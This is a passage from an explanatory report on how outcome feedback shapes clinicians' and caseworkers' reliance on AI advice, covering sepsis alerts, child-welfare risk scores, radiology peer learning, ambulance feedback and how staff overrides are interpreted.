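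But the comparison is between different studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who show people the right answers may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. The team repeated the analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro's group considered, and the effects kept the same direction, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The most encouraging average, 0.30, rests on 24 results from at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn.

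The re-analysis also used data on individual cases, which three studies had released. When the AI was better than the participants, they relied on it more over time if the task gave them informative signals, but not otherwise. This learning would not show up in studies that report only an average over all cases, so the re-analysis may understate the benefit of feedback.

### Feedback raises trust more than accuracy

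One experiment outside those 74 studies assigned feedback at random. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people in two online experiments to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants read each couple's ages, races, shared interests and ratings of each other, and gave a probability. They then saw the same couples again with an AI's prediction and could revise their answers. The first two of the twelve couples were for practice.

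Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw a chart of the factors that influenced its predictions in general or its prediction for that couple. After each revised answer, half of each group learned whether the couple had gone on a second date. They could use this information only for later couples.

The researchers measured trust by what people did with the advice:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − AI's answer)

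Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its answer. Ahn and colleagues left out cases where the first answer was within 15 points of the AI's.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects. The general chart detectably increased trust in one experiment but not the other, and the chart for the individual couple didn't in either. Combining a chart with feedback added nothing beyond their separate effects. These results don't contradict the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, because trust in the AI is different from the accuracy of the joint decision.

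Accuracy changed only modestly in the speed-dating experiments, although the AI was on average better than the participants. This may be explained by the same arithmetic as in the doctor's case. If she goes from following the AI in a random half of their disagreements to following it in three-quarters, her trust rises a lot, but her accuracy rises only from 77.5% to 78.75%. To do much better, she would have to follow the AI more often when it is right without also following it more often when it is wrong, a distinction that the weight of advice doesn't measure.

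Outcomes were also much easier to learn from in this task than in hospital work. Participants got a clear answer within moments of each prediction, and their predictions did not affect whether the couple met again. A sepsis team that received outcomes days later, for patients it had treated, might respond quite differently.

### What people can do without the AI

An operator still needs her own judgement when the system is down or when it is wrong and she has to override it. An experiment that measures performance only while the AI is available can't show whether she is gaining or losing that judgement.

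*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Federico Cabitza and Lucia Vicente that tested medical students after AI help was withdrawn. The students first practised a simulated diagnosis, 221 of them with an AI's help. Seventy received its advice, 94 received its advice and a statement of its confidence, and 57 learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All of them then diagnosed 70 cases alone. The right answer depended on a hidden criterion in 30 of these cases and on criteria the students knew in the other 40.

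| Accuracy without the AI | Advice | Advice with confidence | Advice with case-by-case feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, the feedback group did 7.8 points better than the group with plain advice (95% interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points better than the group that also saw the AI's confidence (95% interval 3.1 to 16.1). The students seem to have learned something from the feedback that the other groups missed.

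The feedback group may have scored higher on the hidden-criterion cases simply because its members had become readier to answer "positive", which was correct for every one of those cases. That tendency would lower their scores on any known-criterion cases where the answer was "negative". The feedback group did score lower on the known-criterion cases, though the reanalysis didn't test that difference. Across all 70 cases, it averaged less than one more correct answer than the group that had plain advice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude only that the type of support affected what students did later, and leave open whether their diagnostic skill improved. Birth month determined each student's group, which is probably close to random but isn't true random assignment.

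People who work with an AI can also learn its mistakes. The same paper discusses an earlier experiment by Vicente, Cabitza and others with 86 medical students, some of whom practised with an AI that was accurate on most cases but systematically wrong on one difficult type. When they later worked alone, they misdiagnosed 26% of the cases of that type, compared with 1% among students who had practised without the AI. They made slightly fewer mistakes than those students on the other, easier cases, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have thought the training was a success.

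Good results with an AI don't guarantee a lasting gain. In a school experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, an AI tutor raised pupils' scores on maths practice problems by 36 points out of 100. In an exam taken minutes later without the tutor, their scores did not differ detectably from those of other pupils. The paper also cites an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors working unaided found fewer precancerous growths after AI assistance had become routine. That study is closer to hospital practice, but it can't establish that the AI caused the decline because it had no random assignment.

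After a hospital introduces outcome feedback, its staff may make better decisions with the AI but be no better than before at making decisions without the AI. To find out, the hospital would have to test them with the AI switched off.

### One case is weak evidence

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. It could lead a doctor to count the sepsis alert for the patient who turned out to have pancreatitis as an error. The system put her risk of sepsis at 9%. If that score was well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 patients like her don't have sepsis, so the alert was consistent with her diagnosis. A doctor who starts dismissing alerts at that level because of her case will usually be right, but will miss about nine patients with sepsis in every hundred.

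People also learn the wrong lesson from lucky decisions. Suppose an alert gives a patient a 9% risk of a bad outcome, and that figure is accurate. A doctor who closes such an alert without looking at the patient will usually hear nothing bad afterwards. After ten good outcomes she may feel that experience has proved her right, but a run of ten would happen about 39% of the time at that level of risk.

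Operators can also overreact to one visible error. An AI that is right 80% of the time will make at least one mistake in the first five cases for about two operators in three. If operators stopped relying on it after its first mistake, most would abandon it within five cases, even though it is more accurate than the doctor in the example. They would also have little chance of discovering that it was more accurate, because they couldn't compare advice they no longer opened with what happened.

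People's early impressions of an AI seem to affect how much they rely on it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people judged whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Those who first saw a correct suggestion from the AI relied on it more, and deferred to it more when they shouldn't have, than those who first saw a wrong one. Because which case comes first is a matter of chance, two equally able nurses on the same ward could settle into different habits with the same alert.

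People don't always overreact, though. Participants in the speed-dating experiments presumably saw some of the AI's poor predictions as well as its good ones in the feedback, and their average trust still rose.

### Blaming the wrong decision

If several systems advise on a series of decisions, an operator who learns only the final result has to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh studied this problem with a naval video game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many of five aircraft to send to attack the enemy's carrier and how many to use to defend their own. One AI adviser recommends a number for the attack and another for the defence. Twenty-six people played six games each and saw their final score after every game.

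The defence adviser favoured sending several defenders at once as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored higher when they sent defenders late and gradually. The choice of defence mattered most, and the timing of the attack had much less effect. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from an early attack to a late one, which they seldom did after a good game. After heavy losses, players also tended to adopt more cautious strategies overall.

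Parakh and Feigh attribute the change in the attack to misplaced blame, which they think the wait for the result made worse. But some players may have identified the right problem and chosen a weak remedy, since an aircraft held back from the attack remains available for defence. The experiment also can't show that delay was the cause, because it had no version in which players learned the effect of each decision immediately, and everyone could watch a running score during the game.

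This difficulty is familiar in hospitals. For example, a patient may die after a sepsis alert, a triage score and a bed-management system have all influenced her care. If her doctor hears only that she died and remembers only the alert, the doctor may lose confidence in it, even if the actual problem was a six-hour wait for a bed.

### Drawing the wrong lesson from a correct prediction

An operator can also go wrong because she misunderstands what the AI learned from. Suppose an AI predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. This prediction can support opposite decisions, depending on how the patients in the training data were treated. If they received very little treatment, a doctor might reasonably hope that heavy treatment would give this patient longer. If they all received the heaviest treatment available, she might prefer to spare him the side effects.

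*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. The decision-maker first uses the AI's prediction to revise her beliefs about past patients and the treatment, then chooses what to do based on the revised beliefs. She is a perfect Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

In one of their cases, higher outcomes are better and each patient's outcome follows this formula:

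outcome = starting health + effect of treatment × dose + chance variation

Dose here means the difference from the standard dose, so 0 is standard, 1 is higher and −1 is lower. Past patients received a dose of 1 on average, and each unit of dose improves the outcome by 1 point. The AI predicts outcomes from starting health alone. For a patient whose starting health is 1, it predicts 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is correct for patients treated as past patients were.

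The doctor initially expects the treatment to help, and without the prediction she would have given the higher dose. But she is certain, wrongly, that past patients received an average dose of −1. To explain the prediction, she solves 2 = 1 + effect × (−1) and concludes that the effect is −1, which means the treatment does harm. She therefore chooses the standard dose, and the patient's expected outcome is 1 instead of 2. The AI was perfectly calibrated and the doctor reasoned without error, but the patient would have done better if the doctor had never seen the prediction.

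Telling her how past patients were treated corrects this. Once she knows the true average dose was 1, the equation becomes 2 = 1 + effect × 1, so she concludes that the treatment helps and gives the higher dose.

Outcome feedback alone might never correct her mistaken belief. She now expects patients with a starting health of 1 to score 1 on the standard dose, and on average they do. She could discover the mistake only if somebody gave such patients a different dose.

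Nyberg and colleagues also simulated many other combinations of beliefs. When the doctor was wrong only about the effect of the treatment, the AI's prediction corrected her and patients did better. When she was wrong about how doctors had treated patients in the past, the prediction could mislead her and leave her patients worse off than with no AI. The simulations used simple linear relationships and a single round of learning. Real doctors aren't perfect Bayesians, and few would infer so much from one number. But the model shows that more careful reasoning can't make up for a wrong belief about the training data, and only the developer may be able to correct that belief.

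### How many outcomes it takes

The doctor in the earlier example is right in 75% of cases, and the AI is right in 80%. If she knows all about the training data, remembers every case and has no biases, how long will it take her to learn that the AI is better?

The AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, so she has to distinguish a rate of 67% from the 50% she would expect if they were equally good. If she accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one, the number of disagreements she needs is about

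((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.67 × 0.33)) / (0.67 − 0.50))² ≈ 68

Since they disagree in only 15% of cases, she needs about 450 cases with known outcomes. At five a week, that takes about 90 weeks, and the developer may well have updated the model before then.

She will form an opinion long before that. After three months she will have seen about ten disagreements, and there is a 21% chance that she was right in at least five of them. About one doctor in five would therefore conclude, from accurate memories of these cases, that she was at least as good as the AI.

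Learning which kinds of cases she judges better than the AI is no faster. Suppose a third of the disagreements concern patients recovering from surgery, and she is right in four out of five of those. If she followed her own judgment for these patients and the AI's for the rest, she would be right in 83% of all cases. But surgical disagreements make up only 5% of her cases, and she needs about 20 of them to be reasonably sure of the pattern, which again means about 400 known outcomes. She also has to think of checking surgical patients separately. If she checks ten groups of patients for a pattern, applying the same 5% standard to each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck alone.

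Pooling cases makes the wait much shorter. Thirty doctors who each have five known outcomes a week would together reach 450 in three weeks. They would then know how the AI compares with the doctors as a group. A particularly good doctor might still be right to trust herself more, but the comparison would give her a much better starting point than her own first ten disagreements with the AI.

A hospital can also look up the outcomes of disagreements first. If the doctor sees 40 patients a week, she will disagree with the AI about six of them, and following up only those would give her 68 outcomes in less than three months. The hospital would still need a sample of the cases where she and the AI agreed, because in this example they are both wrong as often as they disagree. All these figures assume that the outcome becomes known whatever the doctor decides and that her decision doesn't change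 it. In child protection neither is true, and no number of cases from one caseworker's own files would be enough.

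## Designing feedback that frontline staff can use

A doctor who relies on her own cases may need about 450 known outcomes to learn that an AI is better than she is. A hospital that wants her to learn faster has to collect outcomes for her, then decide what to send, how often and through whom. The best-tested guide to those choices is research on audit and feedback, the process of measuring professionals' work against a standard and reporting the result to them. A family doctor might learn, for example, that she prescribes antibiotics to 30% of patients with a cold, while the most careful practices in her region prescribe them to 10%.

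### What the trials of audit and feedback found

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed this evidence several times. Its *Audit and feedback* (2026) includes 292 randomised trials from a search up to June 2020. Of these, 177 allowed a comparison of feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures of practice, such as whether a doctor ordered a recommended test. Feedback raised the share of cases handled as recommended by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). But the median gain across 558 measures was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter didn't improve at all.

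The mean is higher than the median partly because a few large gains pull it up and larger trials get more weight in it. In a hospital with 200 sepsis patients a year, a gain of 6.2 points in timely treatment would lead to about 12 more patients being treated on time, and a gain of 2.7 points would lead to about five more.

The reviewers rate the certainty of the average effect as moderate. They judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias, and more than half of the groups in the trials also received some teaching, so feedback wasn't always the only cause of the improvement. Gains were larger where performance had been poor to begin with, and where the feedback had certain features:

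- It described the individual's own practice instead of the team's.
- It compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark. (Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no detectable effect.)
- It involved a local champion, a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew.
- It was interactive, and not just a document or a lecture.
- Someone helped recipients to engage with the results, and there was a plan for improving.

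Most of this list comes from comparing different trials, so an effect attributed to a feature may come from something else that the trials using it had in common. Trials that tested two designs against each other support comparing recipients with their peers rather than giving no comparison, and helping recipients identify the most important clinical problems and act on them.

The reviewers were surprised to find that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, give the usual reason for expecting the opposite, which is that people who see a gap between their performance and their goal try to close it, and a second report showing the same gap is harder to ignore than the first. (Noah Ivers also led the Cochrane review.) The smaller gains may arise because hospitals use repeated reports for the most stubborn problems,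 or because they send repeated reports automatically but deliver one-off reports with a visit from a colleague. Recipients may also stop reading. The finding is a poor reason to send only one report, but it is a reason not to assume that sending reports monthly makes them more effective.

### What carries over to AI advice

These trials tested feedback on professional practice in general, mostly doctors' prescribing and test-ordering, and not on how staff use AI advice. Ivers and Foy treat audit and feedback as a different tool from decision support, because decision support prompts a decision about one patient during the consultation, while audit and feedback shows a clinician her pattern of practice later, when no patient is waiting. A report on how a nurse has handled sepsis alerts would be audit and feedback on her use of decision support.

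The features that make criticism easier to accept and act on probably also help when the feedback is about AI-assisted decisions. Whether the subject is hand-washing or alerts, a nurse has the same reasons to prefer feedback that covers her own results, comes from a colleague she trusts and includes a specific suggestion.

The 6.2-point figure doesn't apply to feedback on AI advice, because audits usually measure practice against a standard that defines the right action in advance. No such standard exists for an alert that is sometimes wrong. If a hospital makes accepting the advice its standard, successful feedback will lead staff to accept more bad advice too. Ivers and Foy warn that feedback can lead people to manipulate the data or neglect whatever the audit doesn't measure. A nurse with an acceptance target could do both by clicking "agree" and then carrying on as before.

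Comparing staff with top performers is also risky when performance is measured by outcomes. Suppose 20 nurses each disagree with a system ten times, with an even chance of being right each time. The chance that at least one of them will be right eight or more times is about two in three. If a report presented that nurse as an example to follow, the other 19 would be copying someone who had only been lucky.

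### Getting outcomes from one service to another

Unlike an audit of prescribing, outcome feedback often has to come from another department or organisation, where the outcome happened. *Bridging the feedback gap*, the 2021 article by Cifra and colleagues, takes a sociotechnical approach to this problem, considering the software together with the people, routines and rules around it. Even if a hospital links its databases, feedback can still fail because no one has the job of sending the result, it arrives in the middle of a shift, or staff believe that privacy rules forbid sharing it. Technical faults can also stop feedback, as when an old software setting deleted some of the Iowa reports.

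Cifra and colleagues suggest sending feedback through the electronic record. Any member of the care team could send it, recipients could read it when they had time, and a fixed format would keep it relevant. They argue that both integrated and fragmented health systems need this kind of design, so a shared record isn't enough by itself.

The feedback gap is especially wide between ambulances and hospitals. *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback* surveyed more than 400 ambulance staff in Germany. One in three received no feedback on their work, and a quarter never heard how the hospital had treated their patients. Those who did hear usually had to ask at the hospital or find out from colleagues. More than 90% wanted official feedback on the hospital's diagnosis.

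*Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* (Wilson, Janes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies and combined the results of 30. On average, feedback of all kinds improved care by half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.67), with gains of 0.47 in clinical decisions and 0.22 in survival. These figures are probably too high. None of the 30 studies was randomised, and most compared the same service before and after it introduced feedback, so other changes made at the same time could explain part of the gain. The reviewers also used the largest result when a study had several of one type. They would expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.64 and 1.64 (the prediction interval), so a new scheme could do harm, have no effect, or help a great deal.

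The review contains very little evidence on feedback about outcomes. Of the 42 studies that tried out or described a feedback scheme, 31 used audit and feedback, four combined an audit with patient outcomes, and only one gave outcomes alone. In that study, ambulance crews told dispatchers what they found wrong with the patient on arrival, whether the patient needed transport, and how urgent the case was. A dispatch service that uses AI advice could collect the same information whenever it sends a crew, since the crew sees within minutes whether the call was as serious as the software estimated.

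Snowsill, Cracolici and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitated hospital-to-pre-hospital feedback for professional development (PHEM Feedback)*, describe a scheme that deals with both privacy and interpretation. A clinician at an ambulance station or air ambulance service asks about a patient. A small team at the hospital finds the answer and gives it to a senior ambulance colleague, who discusses the case with the clinician. The evaluation of the first 12 months used a questionnaire on participants' experiences, so it can't establish whether their later decisions improved. Having a colleague from the same profession interpret the feedback seems sensible, because in one British scheme that *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* examined, hospital clinicians' comments sometimes didn't fit what paramedics are trained and permitted to do. Feedback in that scheme took between one and six months,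 and the person running it worried that this was too late to be useful.

### Whether bad news harms staff

Outcome feedback can hurt the person who receives it, especially when it brings news of a death or a missed diagnosis. Paramedics interviewed for *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach* expected that it might damage their confidence, and warned against reading too much into an outcome, but they also expected it to reassure them. A paramedic in *The role of feedback in emergency ambulance services*, who sometimes asked hospital staff whether a patient was all right, called the lack of news "a big frustrating part of the job". These studies recorded what staff fear and want, but didn't measure distress before and after a feedback scheme began.

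AI advice could make bad news worse because it leaves a dated record of the warning. A paramedic who misjudged a patient without AI advice can usually tell herself that nobody knew better at the time, which is harder for a nurse who closed an alert for a patient who later died. If the system had put the risk at only 9%, the nurse's feedback report should say so, because the warning will look much clearer afterwards than it was. A hospital can also let staff choose when to open a report, have a colleague deliver the worst news in person, and send good outcomes along with the bad. Sending only bad outcomes would be unkind and would mislead staff about how often they are wrong.

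### Reviewing missed findings in radiology

Radiologists have tried both grading each other's mistakes and discussing them without grades. In a typical grading scheme, a radiologist who opens a new scan also reads a colleague's report on the patient's previous scan and scores how much she disagrees with it. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, built such a scheme into the software of a busy outpatient practice. The software picked 2,241 cases at random, and radiologists reviewed 1,705 (76%). Random selection brings in ordinary cases, and reviews are easier to complete when they are part of normal work. But the score only measures agreement between two radiologists, either of whom may be wrong.

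Disagreement rates are also hard to compare between hospitals. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* cites a comparison that found major discrepancies in 5.8% of cases and minor ones in 21.1%, but notes that studies classify discrepancies differently.

A more serious problem with grading was that hospitals could use the scores to calculate an error rate for each radiologist and include it in their performance evaluation, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*. Radiologists then under-reported errors and saw little value in the exercise, which rarely identified poor performers. Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which they discuss errors without scoring them and keep the discussion separate from performance evaluation. Reports of errors increased after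 the change, and radiologists found the new approach fairer and more useful. The additional reports give departments more errors to learn from, but they don't prove that patients fared better.

*Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes how one radiology department collects and reviews cases for peer learning. Radiologists submit cases through the dictation software they already use for their reports. They submit some cases because the department requires it and others because they think colleagues could learn from them. A committee reviews the submissions every month. *Feedback in radiology* recommends that such meetings also include difficult diagnoses that someone got right. A department that uses AI to read scans could add cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed and a later operation or scan showed which was right. It could include correct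 overrides of the AI as well as mistaken ones, because both would be equally instructive.

### Call screeners who use a risk score

Child protection is an example of what staff learn when software advises them for years but they hear little about outcomes. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a risk score since 2016. When someone reports that a child is at risk, the software gives a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must investigate or formally override the score.

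Most of the workers knew little about how the software worked, because the county limited what it told them so that they wouldn't manipulate the score. Screeners taught themselves by guessing a family's score before running the software, sometimes as a game with colleagues, and by running it again without one relative to see how much that person affected the score. Their guesses were often accurate, but being able to predict the score doesn't show a screener whether it is right.

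The researchers asked how workers relied on the score and what they wanted to change, but not how often they learned what happened to a child. The study does describe one way supervisors got feedback. When they sent a case for investigation against their own judgement because the score was high, the caseworkers who investigated it sometimes complained to them. Supervisors can learn about unnecessary investigations from these complaints, but not about children who needed an investigation and didn't get one.

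Workers mainly asked for explanations. They wanted to know which facts and relatives had raised a score, to test how removing something would change it, and to have help justifying a decision to the caseworkers, who don't see the score. In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 screeners and supervisors ideas for redesigning the tool. The workers strongly favoured those that gave them more understanding, control and feedback. One idea was to show what had happened in similar past cases. Discussions of such comparisons revealed discomfort with judging one family by the history of others.

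That discomfort matters when designing outcome feedback. The score predicts removal within two years, but the screeners were trying to decide whether a child was safe now, so an accurate report on removals could still seem irrelevant to them. Removal is also uncommon. In the county that *Better Together?* (2025) studied, 3% of investigated children went into foster care within 90 days, so a worker who followed up 100 of them would expect about three removals.

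The Allegheny interviews are now more than four years old. Later in 2022, *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* reported that researchers had begun designing training for the tool with the workers, including ways to measure what they learned. Beside each family's score, the software in *Better Together?* shows workers how often children at every score level enter foster care within two years. This helps workers understand what a score of 17 means, but it doesn't show them how their own decisions turned out.

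Workers' habits seem to have changed less. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed the decision. They may often have been right. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Allegheny's records, which found that workers as a group were able to override mistaken scores. But caseworkers can give the same reasons when they are wrong, so they need to see outcomes to know whether their decisions were right.

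### When a report becomes surveillance

Staff may suspect that a report meant to help them learn will end up in a disciplinary file. This fear is reasonable. In Allegheny County, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the algorithm's highest scores. No one had told the workers of a limit, but some believed they had exceeded one in certain months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement because of this pressure. The overrides were counted without checking how the cases turned out, so nobody could tell whether the resulting changes in decisions about families were improvements.

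Ambulance staff in some of the studies Wilson and colleagues reviewed also associated feedback with discipline, and the radiologists who hid errors from a scoring system had the same concern. This concern hurts morale and also affects what staff record. If nurses think a manager will read their reasons for closing alerts, they will write reasons that protect themselves, and the hospital will lose the information it needs to improve the alerts.

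The best answer is to separate learning from appraisal, as the radiologists did. A nurse would receive her own results, and managers would see only figures for the whole group. The hospital could still deal with dangerous staff through complaints and incident investigations. It would lose little by giving up individual scores, because they rarely identified a poor radiologist and luck can easily give 20 equally good nurses different scores. Staff would still have to trust the hospital, because the software logs every closed alert and a later manager could decide to use the logs.

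### Single cases, personal reports and team reviews

A hospital can report outcomes to staff one case at a time, in a personal summary of many cases, or in a discussion among colleagues.

| Form | What it teaches best | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Single-case follow-up | What a deceptive case looked like at the time, and how it ended | One outcome is weak evidence, and people tend to follow up the dramatic cases |
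| Pooled personal report | How often she is right when she and the system disagree | Her numbers are small, and her patients may differ from her colleagues' |
| Team case review | Why a case went wrong, including faults in the software or the ward's routine | The team sees the failures without the similar cases that ended well |

Single-case follow-up works well for the patient who was flagged for sepsis but had an inflamed pancreas, because the night doctor still remembers her and can connect the scan to what he saw. According to BMJ's quality and safety blog (2021), the first clinician should ideally hear of an unexpected diagnosis quickly and have time to consider what they could have done differently.

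A pooled report can show whether a single case is typical, but hospitals have less experience with reports on individual clinicians' outcomes. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes LOOP, a platform built between 2019 and 2021 to give emergency doctors such reports. Its developers surveyed 24 physicians, interviewed 11, and had 12 try the software for at least half an hour each. They tested the design but did not test whether doctors who use LOOP make better decisions.

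Team reviews find causes that no individual can see, such as a laboratory whose results reach the software late, but they are poor at showing how common a pattern is. Suppose a team reviews ten patients with sepsis whose alerts were wrongly dismissed as false alarms, and finds that nurses closed six of the alerts within a minute. The team might conclude that closing alerts quickly is dangerous. But if nurses also close 60% of alerts for patients without sepsis within a minute, the six cases are not evidence that speed caused the mistakes. The team needs the pooled figures before it changes the rules, and nurses need a few real cases to understand those figures.

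### A monthly report for one nurse

The report sketched below is for a nurse whose sepsis alert fires at a predicted risk of 6%. All the figures are invented. When an alert fires, she records whether she thinks sepsis is likely, and when she suspects sepsis without an alert, she records that too. Two doctors who can see neither the score nor her opinion later decide whether the patient had sepsis.

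*Your sepsis cases in March, with outcomes known by 14 April. Only you can open this page.*

| Date | System | You | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Alert, 9% | Sepsis unlikely | No sepsis: dehydration |
| 9 March | Alert, 22% | Sepsis unlikely | Sepsis, treated five hours later, recovered |
| 14 March | No alert, 4% | Suspected sepsis | Sepsis from a urinary infection, recovered |
| 21 March | Alert, 7% | Sepsis unlikely | No sepsis: pain after surgery |
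| 27 March | No alert, 3% | Suspected sepsis | No sepsis: reaction to a transfusion |
| 30 March | Alert, 12% | Sepsis unlikely | Not settled yet |

*Disagreements over the last 12 months, with the share of patients who had sepsis. The ranges show how far chance alone could have moved each figure.*

| | Your patients | Patients of all 25 nurses | Average risk predicted for all 25 nurses' patients |
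|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, but nurse thought sepsis unlikely | 4 of 40: 10% (range 4% to 23%) | 60 of 1,000: 6% (range 5% to 8%) | 11% |
| No alert, but nurse suspected sepsis | 5 of 12: 42% (range 19% to 68%) | 90 of 300: 30% (range 25% to 35%) | 3% |

*Your own numbers are too small to show whether you differ from your colleagues. In the same period, two of your patients had sepsis that neither you nor the alert picked out.*

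*One thing to try: check whether the score has doubled in the past six hours before you close an alert. Among the 1,000 patients above, 22% of those whose score had doubled had sepsis, compared with 3% of the rest. If it has doubled, repeat the observations first. Your ward's sepsis nurse can go through any of these cases with you.*

The list of cases helps the nurse remember the patients, and the yearly table helps her avoid judging herself by one bad night. She missed a case of sepsis on 9 March, but over the year 10% of the patients whose alerts she doubted had sepsis, which is compatible with the 6% for all the nurses. The nurses' doubts seem to be informative, because patients whose alerts they doubted had sepsis about half as often as the system predicted. But the hospital wants someone to check on a patient with a 6% risk of sepsis, so their doubts don't justify ignoring the alert.

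The suspicion figures need more caution. Patients whom a nurse suspects of having sepsis get more tests than other patients, so doctors are more likely to find a mild case in them. That extra testing could explain part of the gap between 30% and 3%.

The report follows the Cochrane findings by giving the nurse her individual results, a benchmark, a specific action and a colleague to talk to. The benchmark is the system's prediction rather than the best nurse's record, because of the role of luck discussed earlier. The suggested action is based on the 1,000 pooled cases, since four cases are too few to justify changing how she works. The report also leaves out how many alerts she accepted and how quickly she opened them, because showing her either figure would encourage her to improve it for its own sake.

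A patient may have three nurses in a day, so the hospital needs a rule for assigning each case to a nurse, such as whoever was on duty when the alert fired. For the two patients whom nobody picked out, it could use whoever was on duty in the six hours before the diagnosis. The hospital could also skip the report in any month when no disagreement had a settled outcome, because staff have limited attention and repeated feedback did no better in the trials. The surest way to find out whether the report helps would be to send it to randomly chosen wards first, then compare how often nurses on those wards and nurses on the other wards are right when they disagree with the alert.

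## How staff report problems back to developers

A nurse who reads her monthly report might notice that the sepsis alert keeps firing for patients whose only problem is pain after surgery. She can't change the score, so her observation is useful only if it reaches the developer. To report the problem, she can override the alert and give a reason, leave a comment or rating in the software, or file an incident report. Overrides take a second and are by far the most common, but they are the hardest to interpret.

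### Why an override isn't a label

When a nurse closes an alert, the software logs the time and any reason she picks from a menu. The log stays in the hospital's database until somebody extracts it, and an outside vendor may receive only a monthly total. A developer who gets the full log may be tempted to count every override as a false alarm and retrain the model on that basis.

Staff override alerts for many reasons, so it would be a mistake to treat every override as a report that the alert was wrong. The alert may be wrong, or a nurse may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the patient has just climbed the stairs. She may agree with the alert but have a sicker patient in the next bed. She may also close every alert of that type without reading it.

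Users sometimes override an alert to postpone acting on it, which doesn't imply that the alert was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

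When staff override an alert, they often give no reason or a useless one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter.

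Little research on AI advice has examined overrides. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies and found that none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

### Reading overrides together with outcomes

Knowing what happened to the patient helps, but a single outcome doesn't settle who was right. The table takes an alert that recommends treatment.

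| | Patient does well | Patient does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the advice | Suggests that the advice helped, but the patient might have recovered without treatment | Suggests that the advice was wrong or late, but the patient may have been too ill for any treatment to work |
| Operator overrides the advice | Suggests that the operator was right to doubt it, but the patient may have been lucky, or a colleague may have started treatment later | Suggests that the advice was right, but the patient may have worsened for a reason the treatment wouldn't have changed |

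Each cell shows the result of one decision but not what would have happened with the other. Comparing the two rows doesn't solve this, because nurses probably override the alert for patients who look well. If 20% of patients do badly when nurses follow the alert and 5% do badly when they override it, that doesn't show that overriding is safer.

Outcomes are more informative when an analyst groups many overrides by reason. In an invented example, staff override 1,000 sepsis alerts in a year, and the model's average predicted risk is 10% for each reason group. Reviewers later decide from the charts who had sepsis.

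| How staff closed the alert | Alerts | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient looks well" | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| "Already being treated" | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| No reason, closed within three seconds | 400 | 40 (10%) |

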